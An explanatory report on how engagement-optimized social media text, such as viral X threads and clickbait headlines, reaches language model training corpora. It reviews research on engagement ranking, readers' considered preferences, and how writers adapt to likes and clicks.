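# Engagement-optimized web content as training data for language models

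## How feeds, web text and training data are connected

Engagement-optimized web content is text that people write, and platforms promote, for engagement, the measurable reactions it draws (clicks, likes, reposts, replies and viewing time). Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, so they learn partly from writing that people shaped to get a reaction. Users also post the models' writing on the same platforms. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*, treats machine-written posts as a growing problem across all the social media apps.

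### The route of one post

On 13 August 2026, Ryan Malk, a user of X (formerly Twitter), posted *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, a ten-part thread about the code that ranks posts there. The first post opens with a siren emoji and the word "BREAKING", continues in fragments ("Not a summary. Not a whitepaper."), promises that "This changes everything" and ends with a finger pointing down to the next post. Later in the thread, Malk calls people who still write for likes "invisible". The thread is about how to get reach and is written in a style people use to get it. It also contains a stray instruction, "Attach the visual here", which could be left over from Malk's own plan or from a chatbot's draft, though the text doesn't show which.

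A separate website, Twitter Thread Reader, copied the thread to an ordinary web page and marked that page as open to search engines. The rest of this example is hypothetical, but each step is common. Readers like the thread. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages in bulk, saves the copy. A developer assembling a training corpus, the text from which a language model learns to predict what comes next, runs the page through a filter. The page passes because it is readable English on a technical subject, and a model trains on it along with billions of other pages. A year later, someone asks a chatbot for a post explaining the latest ranking rules. The chatbot produces a post containing a few short negations and a promise that this changes everything. The user publishes it on X, where readers like it too.

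One thread makes no noticeable difference to a model. If the loop matters, it matters because millions of writers do roughly what Malk did.

### Ranking, crawling, filtering, training

Engagement ranking means ordering a feed by the engagement that the platform predicts for each item. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the company's own account, sets out the steps. The system gathers the posts that a user's friends, groups and followed Pages have shared. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, further models predict how the user will respond to each, and the system turns the predictions into a score and sorts by it. X (2026) has published the formula for its own score:

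score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The actions include liking, replying, reposting, clicking and lingering. They also include muting, blocking and reporting, which carry negative weights. In August 2026 Social Media Today passed on the weights that Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson had found in X's source code: 0.5 for a like, about 5 for a reply, about 20 for copying the link, and −234 for a report.

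Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only those two actions, the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Another post has a 4% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. It scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, so it ranks higher in the feed even though the reader is less likely to like it. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the reader will report it, its score drops just below zero. The weights also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code from early December 2026, Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708, compared with the 0.5 used here.

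Web crawls copy posts and articles from the platforms. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, fetches web pages and releases a free archive of them about once a month. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. A platform can therefore block the crawler, but the crawler can still collect copies of the platform's posts from other sites.

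No crawler can fetch everything, so it needs an order of priority. The main measure that Common Crawl uses is harmonic centrality:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u)

Here v is the site being scored, u runs over all the other sites, and d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. Each site one link away adds 1 to the total, and each site two links away adds 1/2. The total measures a kind of popularity among people who make links, so likes on a thread do not directly raise it.

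Raw crawl text is full of menus, spam and duplicates, so developers rarely train on it as is. They first apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that determine which documents stay in the corpus. A rule might drop pages that repeat the same line. A classifier is a small model that scores each page, often by its similarity to examples the developer considers good, so the choice of examples determines what counts as good. Some developers have used readers' votes to label these examples. According to a Mozilla Foundation count cited by Common Crawl, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

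Training itself starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training drives down is the average, over the whole corpus, of

−log p(next token | the tokens before it)

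If the model gives "everything" a 2% chance after "This changes", that token adds about 3.9 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At 20%, it adds about 1.6. The sum does not depend on whether the sentence was true or whether anyone was glad to have read it. Every phrase in the corpus counts, and phrases that occur more often count for more.

Developers first do this in pretraining, which uses a general corpus and is the largest stage. The technical report *EngGPT2* (2026) describes pretraining on about 2.5 trillion tokens in three phases: 600 billion to establish a working baseline, 1.5 trillion for the main run and 400 billion of more carefully chosen text at the end. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, ratings of the model's answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior gets a high score. A pretrained model can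 continue a text in Malk's manner or in the manner of a tax manual, depending on how the text begins. Post-training strongly influences which manner the model uses by default.

Developers can also use continual pretraining, which gives an already trained model more next-token training on new text. *RedOne* (2025) describes a model for social networking services whose developers trained it this way on posts and comments from such services, grouped with data on how users had interacted with them. In such cases, engagement data can reach the model without passing through a public crawl.

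### Three effects

Engagement can affect a corpus through an incentive effect, a selection effect and a recursive effect. These are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

It helps to have a little notation. Let w(x) be the share of texts of type x among everything people and machines write, and s(x) the chance that such a text gets collected and then survives the filters. The share of x in the corpus is proportional to w(x) × s(x). Now let x be bait, meaning text with features that raise engagement while making it worse for the reader, such as a headline that withholds the one fact it advertises. Suppose that without any feeds 10% of all texts would be bait, and that crawlers and filters treat all texts alike. The corpus is then 10% bait as well. (All the shares in this example are invented.)

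The incentive effect is a change in w, because writers write differently in response to the ranking. Based on X's weights, Social Media Today advises optimizing for re-sharing. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in an analysis of the ranking code that Twitter released in 2023, had already named gaming as a risk of publishing such code. Mick uses Claude to go through every release of X's code and list what the algorithm rewards and penalizes, so a language model is already helping writers adapt. Platforms respond too. By Mick's reading, X now labels posts written to bait replies and may stop counting predicted replies in their favor, though Mick could not confirm that this second change was switched on. If incentives raise the share of bait from 10% to 20%, the share in the corpus also rises to 20%, even if the crawler picks pages at random and nobody filters them.

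Incentives to shape web content also come from outside feeds. Common Crawl's blog has urged businesses to make sure their content is in AI training data, as they once made sure they appeared in search results. A writer who follows that advice can write for the training corpus without considering feeds.

The selection effect is a change in s, because popular text is more likely to be crawled or to survive the filter. It can happen without anyone writing differently. For example, a developer could take forum posts written in 2005 for a few dozen regulars and, twenty years later, keep only those with the most votes. If bait is twice as likely as other text to get through, a web with 10% bait yields a corpus with 18%. Feeds can do some of this selection before a crawler arrives. Meta states that a post with many positive interactions will appear higher in people's feeds. More people then see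 it, and some of them copy it or link to it from elsewhere, so likes could influence a crawler that counts only links.

Selection can also reduce the share of bait. Suppose incentives have pushed bait up to 20% of the web, but a filter makes bait half as likely to survive as other text. The corpus ends up with 11% bait, close to the web's share before the incentives raised it. Even a well-founded complaint about the web may therefore not apply to the data models train on.

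The recursive effect arises when model output becomes training data, so that w depends on the previous generation of models. It doesn't require a feed either. A company can generate ten thousand product descriptions that nobody likes or shares, and a crawler can still collect them. By itself, the recursive effect doesn't favor bait. If 10% of a corpus were bait, a model that reproduced the corpus perfectly would produce 10% bait. Real models reproduce their training data imperfectly, and repeated training on their output can cause model collapse, in which models lose rare content first and general quality later.

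These effects are more worrying in combination. If 20% of what people write is bait, and bait is twice as likely as other text to survive selection, the corpus is 33% bait. If a model that reproduces this corpus then writes half of the next round's text, and everything else stays the same, the next corpus is 42% bait. The share rises because the model reproduces the bait that incentives and selection left in the first corpus, and selection then favors bait again. The model doesn't need to add any bias of its own. Deleting all machine-written text would prevent this rise but still leave the corpus at 33% bait.

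### Considered values and the central question

This report judges whether text is "worse for the reader" by the reader's considered values, meaning what they endorse on reflection, rather than by what they click on or react to in the moment. For example, someone may open every post about a celebrity's divorce and still, after thinking about it, prefer a feed without them.

Researchers usually approach this through a related distinction between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behavior, and stated preferences, which people report. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's engagement ranking with what users say they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) comes closer to studying reflection, because its participants,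 young adults in the United States, arranged feeds themselves and reasoned through the trade-offs as they did so.

Stated preferences are imperfect evidence of considered values, because people answer surveys in a hurry and sometimes choose answers that make them look good. Engagement can also be deliberate, and a person who copies a link to send to a sister may have thought hard about it. Meta writes that its system predicts what users will find "most valuable and relevant", but nearly all the predictions it lists concern behavior, such as whether a user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen or stay long on a linked site. The listed prediction closest to asking users what they value is whether they will press the "Show more" button. Such a system serves users' considered values when their behavior matches those values, but when the two differ, it has little except behavior to go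 on.

The central question is whether a corpus shaped by engagement teaches a model something other than what people would endorse, and whether that still matters after filtering and post-training. It may well not matter much. Filters may remove the worst of the text, and a model may learn bait as one style among many. Knowing that style would help it recognize bait, and post-training would keep it out of ordinary answers. Alternatively, engagement could affect which subjects come up at all and how angrily people discuss them, which a filter for spam or bad grammar would miss. Post-training is not a complete fix either, because some of the ratings it relies on are also quick reactions.

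The question is hard to pose exactly for two reasons. First, people disagree on reflection as well as in the moment, so researchers can't check a model against a single set of considered values. They can use a weaker standard and look for features that hardly anyone endorses on reflection, such as headlines that hide the news. Second, the comparison needs a baseline, and there has probably never been a corpus unaffected by the desire to attract attention. Newspapers used headlines to sell copies long before there were feeds. It is more useful to compare a corpus with others that a developer could have built.

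It is uncertain how much engagement-shaped text current models have trained on. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) explains that developers often keep their training mixtures secret, and that the share of social media text in them depends on crawler coverage, filtering, deduplication, which languages were kept and how heavily each source was weighted. Its experiments continue training existing models on a controlled stream of posts from X, where each post's likes, reposts and replies can be counted. They do not measure the share of such text in current training mixtures.

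## What engagement ranking rewards and what readers value

Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, and for many purposes behavior is a good guide to what people want. Someone who buys the same bread every week probably likes it. Behavior is a worse guide when people act on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have wanted more, but the host can't tell the two cases apart from how fast the bowls empty.

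### More scrolling, less satisfaction

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. The model counts only the reflective self's satisfaction as the user's welfare. It has four quantities:

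- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is "moreishness", the chance that a post triggers the impulse to see one more.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse carries the user through another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. The expected satisfaction S and session length T are therefore

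S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let only moreishness change:

| Moreishness p | Average posts per session | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

When moreishness exceeds 5/6, a visit would leave the user worse off on average, so the user's reflective self stops opening the app. If a platform raised moreishness step by step, engagement would climb until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the level that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero satisfaction.

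Now suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and finds posts that hold the reflective self's interest longer, so that q rises to 0.9. The average session is again 10 posts, but satisfaction is 10. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish this case from the one in the bottom row of the table. The model's platform is trying to make its users happy and doesn't care about advertising revenue, so the error comes entirely from how it interprets their behavior.

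Moreishness isn't always bad. A funny, well-paced explanation of tax law is moreish, for example. If more moreish posts are also more valuable, say v = 2 + p, satisfaction rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls, reaching zero only near p = 0.9.

### The Twitter audit

The model shows that engagement and satisfaction can diverge, but finding out whether they do requires asking users. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* compared what young adults engaged with in a mock feed with what they said they wanted. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a news-rating service, scores as unreliable. The researchers kept only people who showed a gap, for a final sample of twenty, so the study doesn't measure how common the gap is.

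In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited a larger group, 806 Twitter users in the United States, and asked them about tweets from their own feeds. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked feed, behind an overlay so that the user didn't see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. This chronological feed is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both feeds will contain angry tweets, and only the excess in the ranked feed can be attributed to the algorithm.

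Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. They also answered questions about political tweets. The table gives the ranked feed's difference from the chronological one in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
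|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The bottom row comes closest to measuring readers' considered values, and it is less unfavorable to engagement ranking than the rows about anger might suggest. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ones that engagement ranking selected. Those tweets made them angrier but also a little happier (+0.12). However, they wanted the political tweets that the ranking selected less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order.

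Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the user wanted tweets like it, and kept the top ten. Tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in the engagement feed. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because fewer came from the user's political opponents. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side. Engagement ranking had picked about half of the small pool, however, so the pool may have held few civil tweets from opponents.

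The audit has other limits. It is a snapshot, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, whereas users normally scroll past most of them. Labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results for the tweets' content, so the findings don't depend only on readers' political slant. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, since people follow accounts that the ranking showed them and writers adapt to what the ranking rewards.

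### Likes, reposts and replies

A more recent audit suggests that how well a feed matches its readers' values depends largely on which kind of engagement the platform counts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values of 715 American users with those expressed in posts on X. A language model labeled the posts using a standard list of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings of the values) to 1 (identical rankings), the accounts people followed scored 0.30 against their own values. The posts that the feed promoted from those accounts scored −0.15, so the ranking favored posts that fit users' values less well than the accounts they had chosen.

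Users' own actions may explain this. Likes matched their values at 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans, and reposts at 0.41 and 0.28. Replies hardly matched at all (−0.07 and 0.06), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues found that replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but they point out that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to code Twitter published in 2023.

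These engagement figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by experiment. The mismatch itself is clear for Democrats (−0.23, and −0.20 in a replication). For Republicans, the figure was close to zero and turned slightly positive in the replication. Public like and repost counts matched participants' values less well than their own likes and reposts did. This matters for training data because anyone collecting posts from outside the platform sees only the public counts.

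### Headlines at Upworthy

Engagement data from feeds don't separate the effect of a story's subject from the effect of its wording. Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait in the 2010s, separated the two in randomized trials that showed different visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 12,448 of these trials, filtered from 22,743. The analyzed trials include 53,699 headlines, which received about 205 million displays and 2.8 million clicks.

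In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or roughly 320 extra clicks per million displays. An editor who tests every headline would learn from this difference, even though it is too small for readers to notice.

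Other features of a headline can matter much more than whether it contains a negative word. In one trial, two headlines for the same story both contained one, but the headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" drew clicks from 1.10% of viewers, while the one calling the story "Incredibly Troubling" drew 0.66%. The method is also crude, since it counts words from a dictionary. It scored the "kind" in "kind of important" as positive, and the second most common positive word was "pretty", which is often just an adverb in headlines.

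All the trials come from one publisher, whose editors often wrote 25 headlines per story and tested only the most promising. Its click rates also fell steeply over the years, which Robertson and colleagues take to mean that the style worked best while it was new. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports a similar pattern for sharing links. Neither result shows that readers were badly served. Upworthy recorded clicks but didn't ask whether people were glad they had clicked, and a negative word in a headline about a grim event is accurate.

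### Experiments that changed people's feeds

If engagement ranking shows people hostile posts they don't want, changing the ranking should help them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes. Moving these posts down for a week made participants 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and moving more of them up made participants 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw fewer such posts also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness while scrolling, but the survey afterwards found no emotional effect.

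Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly. Hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate ones, but political posts as a whole got more than other posts, and about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile. A ranking that favors political posts will therefore promote hostile ones too, even if hostility itself does not increase engagement.

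Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on wellbeing or on affective polarization (hostility toward supporters of the other party). The bad feelings that Milli and colleagues measured for individual tweets may not cause lasting changes in either.

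In the same experiment, posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Switching the algorithm off changed neither opinions nor polarization, perhaps because people kept following the activists they had found through it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from switching off the ranked feed.

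In the largest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five alternative rankings with those of Facebook, Reddit and X, following 9,386 desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the alternatives promoted constructive posts, and others added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so on X at least, the existing ranking did not keep people longest.

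Yet users reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings (by 0.04 standard deviations). The decline came mainly from the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. A version that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage reduced polarization without a significant decline in reported experience. Feeds designed for the public good can evidently fail to match what readers value, just as feeds ranked by clicks can.

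### Are clicks more honest than survey answers?

Economists have a standard argument for trusting what people do over what they say. Readers spend a little time when they click, but they give up nothing when they answer a survey, and they may answer to please the researcher or to seem interested in serious subjects such as trade policy. On this view, the gap between clicks and survey answers shows only that people flatter themselves, and the platform is right to ignore it.

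However, following, liking and reposting are also behavior, and in the data from Epstein and colleagues they all agreed fairly well with what people said they valued. Only replies did not. Much of the conflict is therefore between deliberate and reactive behavior, and the survey answers match the deliberate kind better. Participants also didn't always give answers that made them look good. Those in the study by Milli and colleagues asked to hear less from their opponents, though people trying to impress the researchers would presumably have asked to hear more.

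Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested the objection more directly in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They trained one set of models to predict which news articles a person would "actually" want to read, and another to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. They then compared the two kinds of recommendation among 6,488 new participants, in the 2,504 cases where the recommendations differed. The "actual" models tended to suggest a celebrity paternity scandal, for instance, while the "ideal" models tended to suggest personal finance tips.

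People chose to read the "actual" recommendation more often (52% against 40%) and enjoyed it more. But those given the "ideal" one felt better off after reading it (3.9 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale), thought their time better spent and said they would pay more for the service. Participants who only wanted to look good would be unlikely to admit that the "ideal" article was less enjoyable. Still, nobody paid for the service, and every measure except the choice to read is itself a survey answer.

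According to Milli and colleagues, industry experts at the workshop that produced *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can make users more likely to stay with a platform. This suggests that the answers contain real information about what users value.

The objection is correct that enjoyment has some value. Even if the reflective self is always right, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume, a person who reads about the paternity scandal after a long day may decide on reflection that it was a good use of ten minutes.

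## How writers adapt to engagement ranking

The studies above compare different rankings of existing posts. Ranking also changes what people post over time, because writers notice which posts do well and make more like them. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between content creators and work out what each will make when all respond as well as they can to the others.

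### The creator game

In the game, several creators compete for one reader. Each makes a single piece of content and decides how much quality and how much bait to put into it. Both raise engagement, and bait is the cheaper way to do so. The reader likes quality and dislikes bait. The platform recommends the piece with the highest engagement, leaving out any piece the reader would rather skip. The winning creator earns a fixed reward, but all the creators pay for their effort. In a simple version,

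engagement = quality + bait

reader's utility = quality − bait + 1

creator's cost = quality + γ × bait

Here γ is how much effort bait takes compared with quality, and it lies between 0 and 1. The reader gets a utility of 1 from a piece made with no effort, and leaves if utility falls below 0.

Suppose adding bait takes no effort, so γ = 0. Each creator then adds as much as the reader will tolerate, which is the piece's quality plus 1. A piece of quality 0 has bait 1 and engagement 1, and a piece of quality 2 has bait 3 and engagement 5. Better content has more bait because the reader has more reason to put up with it. A well-researched article can still be worth reading despite a lurid headline that would drive the reader away from a thin one.

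Immorlica and colleagues prove that higher-quality pieces also contain more bait whenever all readers tolerate bait equally and bait takes effort to produce. When readers differ, the pattern holds within the pieces aimed at each kind of reader, but not always across all pieces. If real creators behave similarly, a developer who keeps only high-quality text will also keep a good deal of bait.

Suppose two creators compete for a reader, and winning the reader is worth 3 units of effort. Neither creator can settle on one level of quality, because the other could win by doing slightly more. In equilibrium, if bait takes no effort, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 3. The table shows what the reader gets on average under this ranking and three alternatives.

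| Ranking | Quality | Bait | Engagement | Reader's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, bait free | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| By engagement, bait half as costly as quality | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| By quality | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under random recommendation, effort doesn't make a creator more likely to be recommended, so both creators post something effortless and the reader gets a benefit of 1. Creators work much harder under engagement ranking, but they also add bait that cancels nearly all the benefit to the reader. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if readers are all alike and would get some value from effortless content, they are always worse off under engagement ranking than under random recommendation.

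The second row shows a more surprising result: when bait takes more effort to make, creators produce less of it, but the quality the reader gets also halves. Creators still need bait to compete, and the effort they put into it can't go into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might improve its content by publishing its ranking formula, because creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game it. If so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's worry about gaming would be partly a reason to publish the formula.

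These results depend on readers being alike. When readers fall into many groups with very different tolerance for bait, each creator can hope to attract only one group, so quality can fall toward zero even if adding bait takes no effort. In some such cases, engagement ranking produces less engagement than ranking by quality would. With two groups, readers can be better or worse off than under random recommendation.

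A more awkward assumption is that readers know how much bait a piece contains before they open it. A headline that withholds the news works because they don't know. For clickbait, Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest reading "the reader leaves" as quitting the platform instead of skipping the piece. But people don't quit after one bad headline, so real creators may be able to add more bait than creators in the game can.

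Immorlica and colleagues used the tweets from Milli and colleagues' audit to test whether quality and bait are correlated. They measured bait by how angry readers rated each tweet's author, and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. It was close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed.

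Likes are also a poor measure of quality here because they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, angry tweets will get more likes even when they are no better than other tweets. The correlation was also positive for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, so the result may show only that emotional tweets are popular.

### Likes and moral outrage

People who post on social media may learn from the reactions they get, though most don't calculate their best move as the creators in the game do. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines removed by force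 from an overbooked plane.

Brady and colleagues trained a classifier on 26,000 labeled tweets to detect moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged tweets drew twice as many likes and shares, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The comparison controlled for how much the user tweeted, their follower count and the feedback on their other tweets.

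The effect was small, and smaller among people with a longer history of tweeting. That fits with learning, because experienced users would already know what their followers like. It may also mean that the study missed much of the learning, which would have happened when these people were new to Twitter.

Users also seemed to pick up the habits of people in their networks. Those with more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and their outrage depended less on likes. But the tweets alone can't show whether the network or the outrage came first, since people who are already outraged may choose to follow extreme accounts.

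Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network and then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. When nine of the 12 tweets were outraged, participants favored outrage by about 5 to 1 in their first choice. When all 12 were neutral, they favored the neutral tweet.

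In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and both groups chose them more often as the rounds went on. In the second, participants who had seen the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those. People evidently learn to post whatever their audience rewards, whether angry or calm. The experiments don't show how strongly they do so in ordinary life, because participants were told to seek likes and picked from tweets other people had written.

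Getting few likes may influence writers less than getting many. In both groups of Twitter users, unusually high feedback for outrage preceded more outrage, but unusually low feedback had no consistent effect. Brady and colleagues suggest that people hardly notice likes they didn't get. Downvotes are easier to notice, and PsyPost describes research in which people whose intensely worded comments received scores below zero tended to moderate their tone the next time they mentioned the same topic. A site with downvotes could therefore discourage some writing that a site with only likes would not.

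### Experiments with extra attention

In field experiments, researchers can give randomly chosen creators more attention and measure how they respond. In the largest one, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of about 1.6 million users' tweets by 16 for two weeks in September 2021, and left those of another 3.2 million users unchanged. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, found that the boosted users spent about 1% more time on Twitter in the following two weeks.

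Individual users differed widely from that average. Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the others, but the median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra engagement must have gone to a minority. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one more like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on the platform, while the most responsive 1% each spent at least two more minutes. Users also wrote more tweets in response. Those who responded most strongly tended to have more followers and older accounts but to use Twitter less regularly.

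Larger jumps in attention seem to have larger effects. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) used two billion Reddit posts to compare people whose posts reached the top fifth by upvotes with people whose posts did not. After such a success, people posted 183% more per day for the next month, and the increase on TikTok was 190%. The first 20 upvotes made a big difference, and the next 200 made a modest one. Success isn't random, but the two groups had been posting at similar rates beforehand. The increase also came suddenly and then faded, which a gradual gain in skill wouldn't explain.

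Srinivasan then ran an experiment in which bots commented on Reddit posts, using text from the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT. Receiving three comments led people to post 15% more over the next week. Receiving six had no effect on average, partly because other users were more likely to downvote the comments or accuse the accounts of being bots. Machine-written comments can therefore lead people to write more, at least when they think the comments come from humans.

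If some writers post more, the mix of text on a platform can change even if nobody changes their style. Suppose that bait makes up 10% of posts and only its writers get extra attention. If they post 15% more as a result, the share of bait rises to 11.3%. If they all have a big success and post 183% more, it rises to 24% for that month. These figures are hypothetical because neither Srinivasan nor Mummalaneni and colleagues report whether the posts that drew attention contained more bait. This effect wouldn't show up in a study that only tracks changes in individual writers' style.

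Other experiments have tested whether creators repeat what won them attention, with conflicting results. In one, described in *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022), researchers anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to randomly chosen posts by 905 users. Recipients then wrote longer and more frequent posts, which were more similar to the awarded post. *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), an early summary of the experiment, reports the same result using three measures of textual similarity.

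The award did not necessarily make Reddit as a whole more repetitive. It had the strongest effect on newcomers, whose posts are usually more novel than those of established members, so the number of fairly novel posts rose. The site's text can stay varied even when individual writers repeat themselves more, and that overall variety is what matters for a training corpus.

*Novelty in Content Creation* reports the opposite effect on individuals. In a randomized experiment on a network for sharing digital art, creators whose work received an award then made pieces that differed more from both the awarded work and their earlier work. Perhaps artists take an award as permission to experiment, while forum users take it as a sign of what to post. But the two experiments also differ in medium, audience and measure of novelty, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the opposite results.

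### Forty million headlines

If writers learn from clicks and likes, their text should gradually contain more of what attracts clicks and likes. Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *The evolution of online news headlines*, looked for this change in about 40 million English-language headlines. Around 9 million come from the New York Times, the Guardian, the Times of India and ABC News Australia and cover roughly the past two decades. The rest come from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010.

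Traditional headlines often compress the news into a noun phrase, as in "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers" from the New York Times. Upworthy's headlines were long and conversational. One about a librarian who refused to lend books to a child ends with "That Backfired For Her", and the reader has to click to find out how. Nickl and colleagues counted features that earlier studies had linked to this style or to higher click rates, including length, verbs, pronouns, question words such as "why", and negative wording.

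News headlines moved away from the style of scientific paper titles and toward that of Upworthy on many stylistic features. They grew by about a quarter of a word per year, or five words over twenty years. Roughly half of the New York Times's headlines were noun phrases in 2000, and that share fell afterwards.

The changes were similar at outlets rated high for journalistic quality, such as the Wall Street Journal and Al Jazeera, and at outlets rated lower, such as the Daily Mail and the New York Post. Nickl and colleagues left out the worst-rated outlets. Negative headlines increased more at right-leaning outlets than at others. Within the New York Times, sections as different as sports and world news changed in the same direction, so a shift in subject matter can't explain the overall trend.

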